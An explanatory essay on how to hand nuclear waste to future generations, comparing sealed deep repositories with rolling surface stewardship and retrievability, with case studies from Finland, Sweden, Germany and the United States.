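Recycling spent nuclear fuel can shorten the time the waste stays dangerous from about 200,000 years to about 10,000, according to Taebi's *Nuclear Power and Justice between Generations* (2010). But recycling also separates out plutonium, which people can use in bombs, so it protects people in the distant future while increasing a danger to people alive now. Sweden and Finland decided against recycling partly for this reason.

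### Burying the waste or looking after it

Sweden and Finland have chosen to put their spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay that keeps water out, and bury them 400 to 500 metres down in bedrock. When the repository is full, workers will fill and seal the tunnels. The barriers should then provide what engineers call passive safety, protecting people without guards, repairs or even anyone knowing the waste is there.

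Under rolling stewardship, each generation keeps the waste in monitored stores, repairs or replaces them as they age, and teaches the next generation to do the same. Gordon Edwards, a Canadian critic of nuclear power, supports the idea and has suggested a regular "changing of the guard" at which the old guardians would teach the new ones about the waste. Every country needs some storage anyway. Noema's *What America Owes The Nuclear Future* explains that fuel comes out of a reactor so hot that it has to cool for decades before burial.

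Supporters of burial point out how often guardians lose control. The Soviet Union built the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in the 1980s and ceased to exist in 1991. In 2022 Russian troops seized the plant from Ukraine, along with the casks of used fuel stored outdoors there. Ice is a threat over longer periods. Whitlock, who works for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes that roughly every 100,000 years glaciers up to four kilometres thick cover much of the northern continents and grind away several metres of ground. They would destroy a surface store but leave a deep repository in place. Whitlock concludes that rolling stewardship, rather than burial, is the option that abandons the waste.

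*Specifying the Concept of Future Generations* (Kermisch, 2015) reports that a surface store should last only 100 to 300 years. People would therefore have to rebuild it between 333 and 1,000 times in 100,000 years, and each demolished building would add to the waste. If each rebuilding had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 333 would succeed would be about 3.5%. Even if each had a 99.9% chance, the chance that all would succeed would be 72% for 333 rebuildings and 37% for 1,000.

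Over 300 years, however, three rebuildings that each have a 99% chance of success have a 97% chance of all succeeding. Rolling stewardship is therefore a reasonable way to wait a few centuries for something better, but a poor permanent plan. Its supporters can point to *Rethinking deep geological disposal* (Jain, Noorikalkhoran and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a reactor system that would remove the need for long-term disposal of the most radioactive waste. The system is still a proposal, and people would have to keep the old fuel safe until it worked.

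Opponents of burial doubt that anyone can predict how rock will behave over such long periods. Joint Project (2025), a network of mostly European groups critical of nuclear power, calls deep disposal "burying and forgetting" and wants other ways to reduce the burden on later generations. According to *Nuclear strata*, a 2025 paper on Switzerland's search for a site, geologists remain uncertain about what lies underground even with drilling and computer models.

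Between 1967 and 1978, Germany buried about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste in an old salt mine at Asse. Water has been leaking into the mine since 1988, and in 2013 parliament ordered the operator to remove the waste. The work should begin in the 2030s and will cost billions of euros. Because Asse was a worn-out mine with none of the barriers that Finland uses, its leaks are weak evidence about whether a purpose-built repository will leak. But the case shows that experts can approve a bad site, and that their successors may want the waste back within decades.

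### The official principles

The nuclear agencies mostly favour burial. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) set out a principle that later generations should not have to do anything to protect themselves from buried waste. The IAEA's *Principles of Radioactive Waste Management Safety Fundamentals* (1995) required countries to avoid imposing "undue burdens" on future generations and to keep predicted effects on their health within limits acceptable today. The IAEA's *GSG-16 Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety in Radioactive Waste Management*, a later guide, keeps the rule on burdens and makes the generations that produce the waste responsible for finding and applying a safe long-term solution.

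In 1995 the waste committee of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency considered the ethics of burial. The World Nuclear Association's *Environmental and Ethical Aspects* reproduces its opinion. The committee said countries should consider fairness among people alive today as well as between generations. It preferred final disposal to stores that need watching, because later societies might neglect them. But it wanted countries to proceed in steps over several decades, so they could change course if they learned something new.

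A panel of the US National Academy of Public Administration said in 1997 that each generation is a trustee for later ones, should not deprive them of a quality of life comparable to its own, and should not risk irreversible harm without a compelling need. But it also said that a generation's main duty is to the living and the generations that follow soon after, and that definite dangers in the near future take priority over hypothetical ones in the distant future. The panel called this a chain of obligation. It fits rolling stewardship well, since each generation has to equip only the next few, but it gives people in the distant future little protection if one generation fails to do so.

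Sparing later generations a burden can conflict with leaving them a choice. A sealed repository needs no work from them, but if they wanted the spent fuel, which still contains a lot of energy, they would have to pay for difficult and possibly dangerous mining. A surface store leaves them free to use the fuel or find a better way to dispose of it, but they have to guard it until they decide. Anyone who cares about their autonomy, or about the option value of waiting, has to weigh that freedom against the work of guarding the fuel.

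Promises of equal protection are hard to keep over such long periods. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency set radiation limits for the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The limits allow people living near the site to receive 15 millirem a year for the next 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years from now. The higher limit partly reflects uncertainty in the forecasts and is still only about a third of what Americans receive from natural sources, but it gives later generations a weaker guarantee.

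### Keeping the waste within reach

Many countries hope to avoid the conflict by making the waste retrievable, which means designing repositories so that people can get it back out. The tunnels might stay open for a century or more, for example, while scientists check whether the canisters are corroding. People could in principle dig up any buried waste, so retrievability is a matter of how much time, money and danger that would involve.

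Easy access also helps thieves. Kermisch cites an IAEA estimate that people could remove waste from an easily accessible repository in a few days, but would need several years with a sealed one.

Kermisch argues that the benefits of access depend on memory. "Close" future generations still know where the waste is and how to handle it, while "remote" ones have forgotten. France's nuclear safety authority thinks it reasonable to expect people to lose this knowledge some time after 500 years. If they lose it soon after that point, close generations will span about the first 0.5% of the 100,000 years for which the waste is dangerous. The table shows which option Kermisch ranks highest in each respect.

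| What matters | While people remember the waste | After they forget it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | Deep repository, open or sealed | Deep repository, open or sealed |
| Avoiding extra waste | Deep repository, open or sealed | Deep repository, open or sealed |
| Strength of the barriers | Sealed repository | Sealed repository |
| Avoiding contact with the waste | Sealed repository | Sealed repository |
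| Monitoring and repair | Surface store | No longer possible |
| Preventing theft and attack | Sealed repository | No longer relevant |
| Freedom to choose another method | Surface store | No longer possible |

Kermisch concludes that sealing the waste is best for remote generations and that keeping it retrievable has fewer benefits than people usually assume. Belgium's waste agency supported this research, but the main point doesn't depend on trusting the agency, because nobody can repair something they don't know about.

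But the table doesn't show how much each row matters relative to the others. Monitoring could matter more than everything else if it revealed a serious fault while people could still fix it, and remote generations would benefit from the repair too. Kermisch also compares a sealed repository with one left open. If people keep the tunnels open for a century and then seal them, remote generations inherit almost the same thing as they would from a repository sealed at the start.

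The practical question is therefore when to seal the repository. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that war or collapse makes people abandon it while it is still open. The chance of abandonment is then about 10% over one century and 26% over three. Suppose also that a century of monitoring has a 2% chance of revealing a serious fault that workers could fix. Waiting a century is worthwhile only if that fault, left unrepaired, would do at least five times as much harm as an abandoned open repository.

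In *Nuclear waste, retrievability and future generations*, a 2023 talk, Kermisch argued that it makes no sense to judge retrievability as a single feature, because it can involve the canisters, the filling material, the layout or the method of closure. Delaying closure is the riskiest way to provide it. A government could instead use canisters that are easy to lift out and still seal the tunnels on schedule.

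Schwarz (2022), in *Intergenerational justice starts now*, surveyed 716 people in Germany, most of them recruited through groups interested in the issue, and found no clear preference overall between sealing a repository immediately for the sake of future generations and keeping it open for their sake. On a scale from 0 to 10, sealing averaged 5.06 and keeping it open averaged 5.14, but respondents disagreed strongly, using the whole scale for both. German law combines the two aims by requiring that the waste remain recoverable for 500 years after burial.

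### Finland and the United States

In 1983 Finland's government set a timetable for choosing a nuclear waste site by 2000 and starting disposal by 2020. The municipality of Eurajoki, which already had reactors, could have vetoed the repository, but in 2000 its council approved it by 20 votes to 7. Parliament agreed the next year by 159 votes to 3. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's nuclear operators, then dug the Onkalo repository more than 400 metres down, with room for about 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel. Construction cost around €1 billion, and the operators pay into a state fund that covers the disposal of their waste.

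In August 2024 Posiva began a trial run with canisters that contained no used fuel. The safety regulator needed longer than planned to review the operating licence, so the government twice extended the deadline for its opinion, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2024 and then to the end of 2025. According to Tondel and Lindahl, Finland plans to seal the repository in 2120. Even Finland, which has done the most to solve the problem itself, is therefore relying on several later generations to finish the job.

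A 1982 US law committed the government to start taking used fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998. In return, the companies' customers paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards disposal. In 1987 Congress limited the search for a disposal site to Yucca Mountain, despite Nevada's opposition, and the government spent about $15 billion on the project. The Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2009, and Congress soon stopped funding it. No later administration has settled on another site.

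The fuel has stayed at more than 70 sites around the country, many of them beside working reactors. Maine Yankee's reactor stopped generating power in 1996 and workers finished demolishing the plant in 2005, but 60 casks of used fuel are still there. Guarding and maintaining the site costs about $10 million a year. Power companies have sued the government for breaking its promise. By late 2023 the government had paid them more than $10 billion, and it expects to owe tens of billions more. The fund for a repository holds over $40 billion, but a court ruled that the damages can't come out of it, so taxpayers pay them.

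In 2014 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that storage could continue safely indefinitely if no repository ever opened, assuming that people replaced the casks every hundred years and that institutions kept looking after them. The country has therefore drifted into rolling stewardship without choosing it or making the arrangements that supporters of that approach recommend.

Storing spent fuel in casks for a few decades has cost a lot of money but has so far done little known harm to the public. That safety is one reason the delay continues, because politicians can leave the fuel where it is for another term instead of upsetting a state by choosing it for a repository. This is close to what Gardiner calls buck-passing, though the people responsible may have meant to solve the problem.

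The United States does have one deep repository. *Landscape Entrusted* describes the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which stores waste from the nuclear weapons programme 655 metres below the New Mexico desert. In 2014 a drum burst there because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter, and the plant stopped accepting waste for about three years. A repository becomes passively safe only after people have filled and sealed it, and they can make mistakes during the decades before that.

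### What successors need

Handing over nuclear waste responsibly starts with passing on knowledge of the site. The head of the Nuclear Energy Agency described Maxey Flats, an American site for low-level radioactive waste, in a talk reported by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). Poor records and lost knowledge there led to enormous clean-up costs within decades. Successors also need training, because they can't learn every skill from records. One way to find out whether the knowledge has survived is to have a team that has never seen the site use the records to identify what is there, without help from retired staff.

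Messages that must last a very long time are much harder to pass on. Tondel and Lindahl found that robbers and archaeologists ignored the curses on Egyptian tombs, and that a threatening Swedish runestone may even have encouraged people to dig for treasure. Along the coast of Japan, earlier generations left hundreds of stones that warn of tsunamis, but people built below most of them anyway. The village of Aneyoshi was an exception. People there kept following the one simple instruction on their stone, not to build any lower, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. Sweden's waste company had a plan for preserving information when Tondel and Lindahl wrote, but its concrete steps covered only the next five years.

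Successors also need money they can spend. A store like Maine Yankee's would need an endowment of about $500 million to produce $10 million a year at a real return of 2%, before paying for any new casks. The American repository fund is large, but Congress has to release the money, so a big balance doesn't prove that a project can go ahead. A cost estimate that keeps rising faster than the fund is also a bad sign.

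Somebody also has to have the authority to act, and nobody is really in charge when each body can truthfully say that it is waiting for another. After Sweden's waste company seals its repository, it will cease to exist and the state will take over responsibility. In the United States, the Department of Energy has the duty to take the fuel, but Congress controls the money and a reluctant state can delay a site for years.

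The handover also needs a fallback in case the successors fail. The simplest test is to ask what would happen if everyone walked away tomorrow. At a well-built sealed repository, very little should happen for thousands of years. A surface store might be safe for decades, but eventually its casks would crack and leak. A plan has no fallback if its safety calculations assume that somebody will always do the maintenance, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's calculations for indefinite storage did.

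Finally, successors should be able to reopen the decision, which requires research on other methods as well as accessible tunnels. Kermisch points out that without such research, later people can only watch the waste. Canada's waste organisation tries to provide both by preparing a repository while leaving room to change the plan as science improves. Reviews should have fixed dates and include at least one serious alternative. If every review approves the existing plan and nobody can describe what evidence would change it, successors cannot reopen the decision in practice.

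A slipping timetable can reveal several of these problems at once. German law set a target of finding a site by 2031, but in 2022 the company responsible said the search would probably last until some time between 2046 and 2068. Such a delay may be worth accepting if it comes from better science, which was the reason Schwarz's respondents were most willing to accept. But the agencies should then extend the funding, the training and the licences of the temporary stores to match, because otherwise they leave their successors a longer job without the means to do it.

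### Dangers that don't wait

Nuclear waste is an unusually easy danger to hand on because it weakens with time. The amount of caesium-137 halves in thirty years without human action, while a danger that doubled every five years would grow 64 times as large in that time. Used fuel also can't copy itself or learn to get past its barriers. A leak would usually spread slowly and harm one region, so later generations would have time to respond and other places to live.

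The United States is 28 years late in taking spent nuclear fuel, and the delay has mainly cost it money. The head of the Nuclear Energy Agency could therefore reasonably tell his audience that taking 30 more years is better than hurrying and failing. Countries have no reason to race one another to produce dangerous waste, so a country that moves slowly and carefully loses very little. The same advice would be wrong for a pathogen that is already spreading, or for a race between companies to build more powerful AI.

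Successors also need different things when a danger develops faster. Records that last for centuries are of little use if the technology changes every few months, so successors have to learn from people who work with the current version. Authority has to be in place before an emergency. Providing a fallback is the biggest difficulty, because biologists know of no barrier that would contain mirror bacteria after they escaped, whereas engineers storing nuclear waste can copy the rock formations that have held natural uranium for over a billion years.

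In the invented case, the partial remedy is the closest thing to a fallback, but only if it keeps working without maintenance. If each generation had to renew it, the government would also be relying on rolling stewardship, and the first failure could end everything.
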